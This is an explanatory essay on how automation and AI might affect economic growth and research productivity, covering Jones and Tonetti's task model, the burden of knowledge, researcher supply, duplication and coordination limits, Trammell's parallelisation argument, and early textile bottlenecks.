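Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation contributed to growth. Their paper, which they label preliminary, covers American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries, including computers and software, from 1987 to 2017. In their model, production consists of many necessary tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Firms switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper.

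At the moment of the switch, both methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines rather than the speed of people. Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined, and its growth has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

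The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks plus growth from all other sources, such as better products. To find it, Jones and Tonetti start with the part of productivity that shows up as more effective labour, which grew 2.3 per cent a year in private business. They estimate that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks would by itself have added about 2.4 per cent a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1 per cent. Total productivity grew 1.2 per cent a year and capital's share was 35 per cent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry they studied.

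For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If the newly automated tasks used more labour than average, freeing that labour would explain more of past growth, and the gap between machines and people would be wider than 3.6 points. If machines mostly took over tasks that used little labour, the gap could be narrower.

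To estimate when tasks were automated, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector, then to estimate what fraction of each task was automated at ten-year intervals. For private business, the average rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and the result is very sensitive to it. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the 3.6-point gap falls to 0.1. An abstract from February 2026, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced, gave a similar gap as at least 5 points, so the estimate also changed considerably within weeks.

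Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. They estimate that private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have become so good at their fixed set of tasks that those tasks cost almost nothing, and nearly all spending would have gone on human work that hardly improved. The result shows how strongly human tasks can hold back progress and how much an economy gains by automating them. The estimate falls to 57 per cent when σ is 0.1. They also assume that inventors would have improved machines just as fast with no new tasks to automate, which is doubtful.

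In the computer industry, a freeze in 1987 would have removed only about 20 per cent of productivity growth. The baseline was as high as 9 percentage points of the industry's 12.8 per cent annual growth, so most of the growth may have come from sources such as better products. The accounting covers the production of goods and services, so it does not measure how much of the research behind those products still depended on people.

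### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the production of ideas to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume steeply diminishing returns, with φ at −2, and run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In his May talk, Jones gave a newer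 figure of 13 per cent growth by 2040 in this simulation.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually take over every task. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines take over everything, growth explodes. In the slower simulation, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from decades of ordinary growth which one the economy was on.

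The slower simulation is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the strength of the feedback is (0.5 + 1.43 × the yearly rate of automation) ÷ 3, and growth can explode if the result is above one. A rate of 1.7 per cent gives a result just under one, and 1.8 per cent gives one just over. Near the threshold, growth changes slowly either way, so a small error would matter little this century but a great deal in the long run.

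### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Critics of the simulations mostly accept the idea of weak links but expect machines to take over those tasks much sooner. The blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, and points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can apply what they learn to many different tasks. Jones and Tonetti name several jobs that people may still do for decades, such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires, and later limits to come from things like energy.

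The forecast depends heavily on robots. If the 78 per cent gain from unlimited cognitive labour arrived over a decade, it would add only about 6 per cent a year, before counting any faster flow of ideas. Growth of 30 per cent would probably also require machines to do most physical work, and the evidence that they will do so by 2030 is much weaker than the evidence for rapid progress in software and mathematics.

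*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

Jones's 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives a reason to expect even very capable machines to have modest effects for some time. He observes that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the owner still has to decide which hypothesis to test. This explains why earlier computers had limited effects, but it applies to AI only as long as people make those decisions better or more cheaply than machines.

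*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) identifies several things the model leaves out. New ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks in a set pattern, whereas real firms have strong reasons to direct their inventions at whatever holds them back most. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a third kind of input, whose numbers would grow with investment rather than with the population. That would weaken the main constraint in the model, the slow growth of human labour. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

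## Why researchers are slow to train and hard to add

Human research labour grows slowly partly because every researcher is born knowing nothing and takes decades to reach the frontier of a field. Governments and companies can raise research spending much faster than universities can train people, so some of the extra money may go into higher pay for existing researchers.

### The burden of knowledge

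Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, started from the premise that researchers cannot hand over what they know the way a laboratory can sell a microscope. Each generation has to learn it again at a limited rate, and the amount to learn grows as technology advances. Jones called this the burden of knowledge.

As a field's knowledge grows, new researchers can train for longer or learn a smaller part of the field. Suppose that designing an aircraft takes 100 units of knowledge and each engineer learns 50, so two engineers can cover the whole design. If the design comes to need 200 units and new engineers train long enough to learn 60, each covers only 30 per cent of the field and a team needs four people. Each new engineer can do less of the design alone, despite having studied more than earlier engineers. Jones gives the microprocessor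 as a real example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn their architecture into a working chip design because neither of them knew how.

In Jones's model, narrower expertise slows growth because people who know more of a field have more ideas. Write B for the percentage by which each researcher's output falls, through narrowing alone, when technology improves by 1 per cent. Leaving aside duplicated work, the long-run growth rate given earlier, n ÷ (1 − φ), then becomes

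growth rate = n ÷ (1 − φ + B)

In the earlier example with φ at 0.5, a B of 0.5 would cut the growth of ideas from 4 to 2 per cent a year, the same rate as if φ had been zero. A growing burden on researchers therefore slows growth just as a shortage of easy discoveries does, and it is impossible to tell the two apart from growth figures alone. AI researchers that did not have to specialise would remove B, but easy discoveries would still be scarce.

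### Evidence from inventors

Jones looked for signs of the burden in 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The patents do not give inventors' ages, so he matched names and postcodes with a public website of birth dates and found ages for about 56,000 people. To measure specialisation, he calculated how often an inventor's next patent was in a different field. He counted only inventors working alone, because a specialist in a team can appear to change fields just by joining different colleagues.

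| Measure | Trend | Technology categories with the same trend |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 | 36 of 36 |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade after 1985 | 29 of 36 |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field | Down about 6% per decade, 1975–1993 | 34 of 36 |

These inventors trained for longer but moved between fields less, and Jones argues that this combination is hard to explain unless the amount to learn has grown. If employers had only begun to ask for more qualifications, inventors would also have trained for longer, but they should then have known more and been able to work in more fields.

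The delay is small. An extra 0.66 years per decade takes less than 2 per cent off a 35-year career, so most of any loss would have to come from specialisation. The age data are the weakest part of the evidence, because they cover only about 7.5 per cent of American inventors, all of whom had at some point held a patent they had not yet assigned to an employer. But Jones cites separate evidence that students in all major fields took longer to finish doctorates between 1967 and 1986.

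Jones also compared fields. He measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors in deeper fields worked in larger teams and changed fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, even though one might expect inventors in deeper fields to start later.

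Jones argues that people choose their fields partly by how long the training takes. Few would enter a field that took much longer to learn unless it paid more, so training times even out and people in fields with more to learn specialise more. A simpler explanation may be that degrees take about the same time in most subjects. In that case, the age at which people start inventing depends partly on how universities organise their courses.

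Academic economics shows similar trends over 45 years. Economists became older at their first publication, cited more articles in it, worked with more co-authors and changed fields less often. Most economists need little equipment, so the rising cost of laboratories is unlikely to explain these trends. Larger teams may still have other causes, such as cheaper communication or pressure to publish more papers.

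### What researchers lose when they change topic

Specialists are also hard to move to new topics. Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang and co-authors, including Jones, studied such moves in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), using millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its authors had cited in their recent work, and counted less overlap as a bigger move. The bigger the move, the less likely the new paper was to be among the most cited in its field. They found this penalty in nearly all areas of science and patenting, and it grew over about five decades.

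Some researchers change topic because their old work is going badly, which could make moving look more harmful to their impact than it is. The COVID-19 pandemic offers a better test because it drew many researchers into a new subject for reasons unrelated to their earlier success. Those who moved further from their previous work to study it still had less impact than those who stayed closer. Citations may exaggerate this loss, since newcomers have fewer colleagues in the field to notice their work.

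The penalty limits how quickly a field can grow. When a subject suddenly becomes important, people from nearby fields can join at once, but they work below their usual standard, and newcomers take years to train.

### Higher budgets and higher pay

If few additional people can do the work, some of a larger budget goes to higher pay for those who already can. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of research workers responds little to pay. Using American survey data on wages, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly. The effect was largest in work related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on the study, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers,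 whose work had little to do with defence, did not get these rises. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

Goolsbee estimated that because of these wage increases, the usual estimates of research policy's effects could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A programme estimated to add 100 units of research would then have added only about 67 to 77. Most of the expected research still took place, but a substantial part of the money only raised the wages of existing researchers. Companies without government funding also had to pay the higher wages, so public research displaced some private research.

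More recent evidence suggests that the supply of researchers has become even less responsive. *Defensive Hiring*, an economics paper, matches American patents from 1970 to 2019 with estimates of their value from stock prices. When the value of patents per inventor in a field rose by 1 per cent, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rose by 0.14 per cent. The rise was 0.17 per cent up to 1995 and 0.07 per cent afterwards. If the same ratios held for large changes, attracting 10 per cent more inventors would have required patent value per inventor to rise by about 75 per cent in the earlier period and to almost four times its level in the later one.

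This decline could mean that changing fields has become harder, but it has other possible causes. Inventors may not respond to a patent's value because their employers usually keep much of it.

Over longer periods, public funding seems to increase research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined all significant changes in research funding at five large American agencies since the Second World War. Increases outside defence led to more innovation and eventually to higher business productivity, with implied returns of 140 to 210 per cent. This is consistent with Goolsbee's findings, because the largest pay rises he found were in defence-related work, and because a supply of researchers that hardly changes in two years may grow considerably in twenty.

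### The doubling of the NIH budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, had such an increase between 1998 and 2003. It rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, or by 66 per cent after allowing for the rising cost of biomedical research. Freeman and Van Reenen (2008), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, concluded that the extra money did not appear to produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew each year, but it had been growing before the doubling, and the growth did not speed up much. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the basic research budget, but their share of American scientific articles did not rise.

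These measures are crude because a count of papers does not measure their quality, and many projects begun in 2002 would have produced their main results several years later. Freeman and Van Reenen say it is difficult to know whether slower growth in spending would have produced more.

The doubling did add junior researchers quickly. Laboratories hired many more postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary posts), and the increase was greatest among those born abroad. Immigration can therefore enlarge a research workforce faster than a country's own universities can, at least when other countries have already trained the researchers.

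The difficulties for young researchers began when the budget stopped growing. Freeman and Van Reenen compare young researchers to firms that build factories. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom leave each year. If its budget lets it grow by 10 per cent in a year, it hires 150 people. If the budget then levels off, the field hires only 50, a fall of two-thirds without any cut in funding. Students who chose the field while it was growing finish their training after hiring has fallen.

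By 2007 the NIH budget had fallen by 10.9 per cent after adjusting for research costs. Between 2003 and 2006 the agency made 20 per cent fewer new awards, yet applications increased because researchers who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. By 2007 they were submitting about two proposals for every grant they won.

In those years, American biomedicine had many trained people waiting for funding, which counts against the idea that a shortage of researchers limited its progress. The modest results from the years of rapid growth are harder to interpret. They could mean that the field had too few experienced people to lead the new projects, that the problems had become harder, or that the results took time to appear.

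The NIH figures also show that people can be slow to start independent research for reasons other than how much they have to learn. The average age at which scientists first won the agency's main grant for individual researchers rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. That is about 2.2 years per decade, more than three times the rate in Jones's data on inventors. The share of grants going to scientists aged 35 or under fell from 22 per cent in 1980 to 3 per cent in 2005. The doubling neither caused nor reversed this trend. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute most of the change to a funding system that favours older researchers and keeps younger ones as postdocs in their laboratories.

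### Whether better tools lightened the burden

Jones thought that better teaching might reduce the burden of knowledge by helping people learn faster, but that human biology probably sets a limit. He also thought that a scientific revolution could simplify a subject, letting newcomers skip much of what their predecessors had to learn. Search tools and computers could help too, because researchers do not need to memorise what they can look up or calculate.

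These tools did not reverse the trends that Jones measured. Personal computers and electronic databases spread through research between 1975 and 1999, but teams kept growing and lone inventors changed field less often. The pivot penalty also kept growing as online search became routine. The burden might have grown faster without such tools, but no study cited here measures the difference. Some tools may have encouraged specialisation, because email makes it easier to rely on a distant expert than to learn a second subject.

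In mathematics, computers may help a great deal and still leave much for people to learn. Carette, Farmer and colleagues, in *Big Math and the One-Brain Barrier*, describe a class of important results that have required more and more human effort, even though some now depend on computers. They argue that people are very good at combining logical inference, calculation, tables of known facts and explanation around a well-organised body of knowledge. Software that does only one of these still needs a person who understands how they fit together.

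The forum essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* disputes that the burden explains why more research has not brought faster growth. The cause may instead be that ideas face more obstacles on the way to becoming products and buildings, or that scientific institutions waste the additional money. But neither directly explains why inventors work in larger teams and change fields less often.

AI tools may help researchers enter an unfamiliar subject more than a search engine does, because they can explain the subject as well as find papers about it. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues, which covered 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI methods such as machine learning published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, but the AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The higher output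 may partly reflect the kind of researcher who took up AI early. The papers also go back decades, and many involved using AI to analyse data, so the study is weak evidence on whether current AI tools make unfamiliar subjects easier to enter.

### Researchers that can be copied

If an AI system could do a researcher's whole job, developers could train it once and copy it, and every copy would start with what the original had learned. A laboratory could then expand without waiting for students to graduate or bidding up the wages of a small group of specialists. It could also shrink without ending anyone's career.

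Such a system might also avoid much of the need to specialise. In his later paper on AI in research, Jones suggests that combining knowledge from many fields may be an essential advantage of AI. He points to systems that search combinations of molecules for new materials, or combinations of steps for ways to make a chemical. People may find these combinations hard or costly to see. A model trained on many subjects should also lose less than a person when it changes topic, though this advantage may be smaller in new areas, where it has little written material to learn from.

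Some of what researchers spend years learning, such as how to get a delicate experiment to work, is not written down. An AI system would have to learn it from people or from its own attempts, though it could then share what it learned with every copy of itself. Copies of the same model might duplicate one another's work, as human researchers do.

Copies of an AI researcher also need chips to run on. If chip production responds to money as slowly as the supply of scientists has, part of a sudden increase in research budgets would go toward higher computing prices. Chip makers would then receive some of the money that once went into physicists' salaries.

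## Why more researchers do not give proportionally more progress

Even if a field could hire or copy researchers freely, its progress would not grow in proportion to their number. People in larger groups spend more time keeping one another informed, duplicate one another's findings more often, and produce more work than their colleagues can read. AI would affect some of these problems more than others.

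### Communication

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now called Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. If every member of a team of n people has to coordinate with every other member, there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. A team of 5 has 10 pairs, and a team of 50 has 1,225.

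Suppose each pair of researchers on a team needs half an hour of conversation in a 40-hour week. In a team of 5, each person spends 2 hours talking, which leaves the team 190 hours for other work. In a team of 50, each person spends 24.5 hours talking, which leaves 775 hours. Ten times as many people therefore do only about four times as much work. Beyond about 40 people, each newcomer reduces the team's total hours for other work.

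Counting every pair overstates the time spent on communication when most people do not need to talk to each other. If the 50 people form ten groups of five and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 100 pairs within groups and 45 among leaders. The team then has 1,855 hours left for other work. Written records and fixed rules for how the parts of a program connect can replace more of the conversations.

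Adding researchers speeds up a project only if the work can be split up. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks how to tell when a crash programme to build human-level AI has become feasible, applies this point to whole fields. Many groups can work on separate sub-problems at once, but money does less to speed up progress on problems that researchers have to solve in order.

AI could also change the size of teams. In the model from Fourie's *AI and the Research Team*, AI makes research cheaper to carry out, so laboratories take on more of it, but AI also takes over tasks that team members used to do. Teams can therefore grow at first and later shrink as AI improves, which leaves fewer people to coordinate.

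### Duplication

A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that finds the same idea as the first adds little, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). If a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each team picks one at random, 10 teams will pick an average of 9.6 different ideas, 100 teams will pick 63 and 200 teams will pick 87.

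This is why the fuller equation for new ideas replaces L, the number of researchers, with L^λ, where λ is below one. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers find 1.41 times as many ideas, and a hundred times as many find ten times as many. Long-run growth falls from n ÷ (1 − φ) to λ × n ÷ (1 − φ), so with λ at 0.5 the earlier example of 4 per cent a year becomes 2 per cent. An estimate of λ from real data will also reflect the time that larger groups lose to communication.

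Such estimates are uncertain. Chan and colleagues average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research and get 1.40. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas duplicated work would make it less than twice as fast. But Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published papers, which may miss people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

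The value of λ matters more for AI than for earlier technologies because the number of researchers could rise so much. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. A thousandfold increase would make progress about 32 times faster if λ is 0.5, and about 16,000 times faster if λ is 1.40. Economists have tested these models only against growth of a few per cent a year, so neither figure is a reliable forecast.

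### More ideas than anyone can work through

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, repeats Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as light-bulb filaments.

The number of possible pairs of ideas follows the same formula as the number of pairs of people in Brooks's teams. A field with 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs to try. If its researchers can try 1,000 pairs a year and one in a hundred yields a new idea, they gain ten ideas in the first year. Those ten ideas create 1,045 new pairs, more than the researchers tried that year, and the next ten create 1,145. The backlog of untried pairs keeps growing, but the field gains only ten ideas a year.

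Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by generating ideas than by processing the abundance of them. Charles Jones notes that the number of possible combinations of ideas therefore plays almost no formal role in the model's growth rate.

In this example, twice as many researchers could try twice as many pairs, but choosing better pairs would also help. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model AI as a guide to which combinations to test, a choice scientists have traditionally made using theory or intuition. If AI raised the success rate from one in a hundred to five in a hundred, the same researchers would find 50 ideas a year.

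Extra researchers add less when all their results compete for the same readers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for this effect in about 90 million papers from 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations. They expected that in large fields, overloaded readers would judge new work by its relation to papers they already knew, and new ideas would arrive too fast for any one of them to spread before others competed with it.

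Citations became more concentrated as fields grew. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations and the least-cited half received 43.7 per cent. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent received 16.7 per cent and the bottom half just over 20 per cent. The leading papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

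New papers in large fields were less likely ever to reach the top 0.1 per cent. Those that did typically got there in less than a year, compared with about nine years in small fields. A paper in a large field that readers overlooked at first seems to have had little chance of gaining attention later.

A stable list of most-cited papers does not necessarily mean slow progress. When Chu and Evans wrote, the same article had been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. It describes a method for measuring small amounts of protein, and biologists may cite it however fast their field is moving. Chu and Evans accept that few people would call molecular biology stagnant. Fields also tend to mature as they grow. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

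### Large and small teams

Adding researchers may also change the kind of work a field produces. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in 2019, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption index, which compares citations to a work with citations to the earlier work it built on:

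disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

For a given paper, F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 85, the index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5 + 85) = 0.05. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and a score of −1 means that they all cite both.

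*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software as teams grew from one to fifty members. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the 5 per cent most cited, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the 5 per cent most disruptive. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for the content of the papers. However, small teams funded by large government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, so size may not be the main cause.

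The index tends to give lower scores to papers with more references, because anyone who cites such a paper is more likely to also cite one of its references. This affects the comparison because larger teams tend to cite more references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, controlled for the number of references and citations and found that disruption rose with team size.

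In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that this analysis counted only the first five years of citations, and that work by small teams takes longer to attract attention. They reproduced the positive result with a five-year window, but the advantage of small teams returned when they counted citations over ten years or more.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, tested both explanations on 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until teams of every size had reference lists of similar length. Disruption then rose with team size for every citation window from two to thirty years, so a longer window does not restore the original finding.

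Huang and Xie also calculated the index against one reference at a time and averaged the results. The new score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It also distinguished 1,469 prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones far better than the old index did. Part of that advantage may come from popularity, because a paper cited much more than each of its references tends to score well. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive, and their results do not cover patents or software.

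The case that large teams write less disruptive papers is now weak. Even if this question were settled, we would not know how much each researcher adds, because ten people who write one paper together might have written several separately.

The criticism also affects some of Chu and Evans's results. Using the same index, they found that the share of papers with a score above zero fell from 49 per cent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13 per cent in fields with 100,000. If longer reference lists are more common in large fields, they could explain part of that fall. Their finding about the concentration of citations does not depend on the index.

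### The technology for dividing research

With an exponent below one, each additional researcher adds less than the last, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds unlimited speed implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so more engineers could work usefully at the same time.

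Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. The term covers whatever helps researchers divide their work, carry out the parts, coordinate them and put the results together. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are another example. In Trammell's model,

useful research input = the smaller of raw research effort and the effort that parallelisation technology can absorb

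If a laboratory's research effort grows a thousandfold, it may be able to use only a twentyfold increase. Doubling the effort again then adds nothing until the laboratory finds better ways to divide the work, which is itself a research problem.

Trammell thinks that parallelisation technology has usually improved fast enough for a shortage of research inputs to be the tighter limit. This fits the view that a lack of researchers held back earlier technologies, but Trammell offers it as a judgement, without measurements, and research inputs also include equipment. If AI made research effort grow much faster than before, the balance could change. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

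| How fast parallelisation technology improves | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Progress accelerates as in the standard models |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology itself | Progress still accelerates explosively, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | The growth rate may rise but does not keep rising |

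The table assumes that the standard models would predict runaway acceleration. Forecasters usually judge whether they would by comparing past improvements in AI software with the growth of research inputs. If software improved more slowly than inputs grew, Trammell's model also rules out an explosion. If software improved faster, any of the three cases is still possible, because the comparison does not measure parallelisation technology.

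AI research cannot avoid the problem by running every experiment at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, far too many to store. Experiments also contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side but do not shorten each one, so the length of training runs also limits progress. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) focuses on the time it takes to develop each new system, but Burtsev accepts that limits on parallel work and coordination could constrain progress before development time does.

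### Whether AI researchers would work together better

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records directly. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore cause a large one-time increase in the number who can usefully work in parallel. That number would still have a limit, which a fast-growing population of AI researchers could eventually reach.

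Copies of one model are also too alike, because their biases are highly correlated. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. In the earlier example of 100 promising ideas, copies with identical judgement might all choose the same one. Assigning each copy a different idea from a central list could prevent this, but it would not help if none of them would think of the best idea. Trammell expects developers to eventually train AI teams that are more varied than human teams, since artificial neural networks are easier to change than brains.

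AI systems could also speed up research in ways other than adding researchers. Each copy could become more capable, including at choosing what to investigate. Copies also presumably would not leave to start rival companies, and some growth models suggest that technology would develop much faster without such departures.

### Trammell's proposed experiment

Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time. One candidate problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible, which programmers compete to do. The experimenters would look for the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or make the group harder to coordinate, then test how much that point moves with better coordination tools.

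It is hard to tell how much of the fall in results per agent comes from working in parallel and how much comes from the remaining improvements being harder to find. A larger population of agents makes the easy improvements sooner and spends more of its time on the hard ones, so its results per agent would fall even with perfect coordination. Comparing how long populations of different sizes take to reach the same training speed would reduce this problem.

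Existing tests do not measure how progress changes as more AI agents work together. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs on a version of the NanoGPT contest, with 18 AI models and up to eight days per run, but it only compares how well different models do research.

In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy set up an AI agent that tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time needed to match an older model, GPT-2, by about 11 per cent. Because the gains added up, several agents working in parallel could probably have found them. Larger advances may be harder to find in parallel if each depends on the one before.

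## What happens when one constraint is removed: textiles and chip design

When engineers speed up the slowest step in a process, output rises only until the next-slowest step limits it. Inventors then tend to turn to that step, so a technology can go through several bottlenecks over a few decades. This happened in cotton textiles and later in chip design. In both, people did most of the slow work, and some bottlenecks lasted much longer than others.

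### Why the gain from each improvement stops

Suppose a factory makes shirts in three stages that run at the same time. Its workers can cut cloth for 150 shirts a day, sew 100 and pack 400, so the factory makes 100 shirts a day. It then makes each stage ten times faster, one stage at a time.

| | Cutting | Sewing | Packing | Shirts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 150 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
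| After faster sewing | 150 | 1,000 | 400 | 150 |
| After faster cutting | 1,500 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| After faster packing | 1,500 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Faster sewing raises output by only half, because the cutters cannot supply cloth for more than 150 shirts. A sewing machine 1.5 times as fast would have raised it just as much. The spare sewing capacity becomes useful later, as the other stages speed up, and once all three stages are ten times faster, the factory makes ten times as many shirts. Anyone who judged the sewing machine soon after it arrived would have undervalued it. If the factory had sped up packing first, output would not have changed.

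Rosenberg (1969) argued in *The Direction of Technological Change* that such imbalances direct inventors' attention. Firms always want to cut costs, so that motive cannot explain why they solve one problem before another. Because they cannot search in every direction, and most need results soon from the plant they already have, they work on "the most restrictive constraint".

One of Rosenberg's examples is high-speed steel, an alloy that stays hard when hot. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, a lathe with tools of this steel made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from a previous maximum of about 20. Existing machine tools could not run that fast or withstand the strain, so engineers had to redesign their frames, gears and controls. Bicycle makers had a similar problem in the 1890s. They began shaping the outside of wheel hubs with a faster tool, and drilling the inside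 then took longer than shaping the outside. They solved this with a drill that carried oil to its cutting edge, which gunsmiths already used to bore barrels.

The historian Thomas Hughes described the same pattern in large technological systems and called the lagging part a reverse salient, a military term for a section of a front line that has fallen behind. TU Delft's *Systems approach* (2010), a set of lecture slides, defines it as a part of the system whose development is falling behind. A part can become a reverse salient without getting worse if the parts around it improve.

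Rosenberg conceded that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. His examples are also mostly imbalances that inventors corrected, so they give little idea of how often a bottleneck remains.

### From scarce yarn to scarce weavers

In early eighteenth-century Britain, families spun yarn and wove cloth at home. One weaver needed yarn from four to eight people at spinning wheels, according to Lumen Learning's *The British Textile Industry*. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a single weaver make much wider cloth. If the shuttle doubled a weaver's output, that weaver would have needed eight to sixteen spinners.

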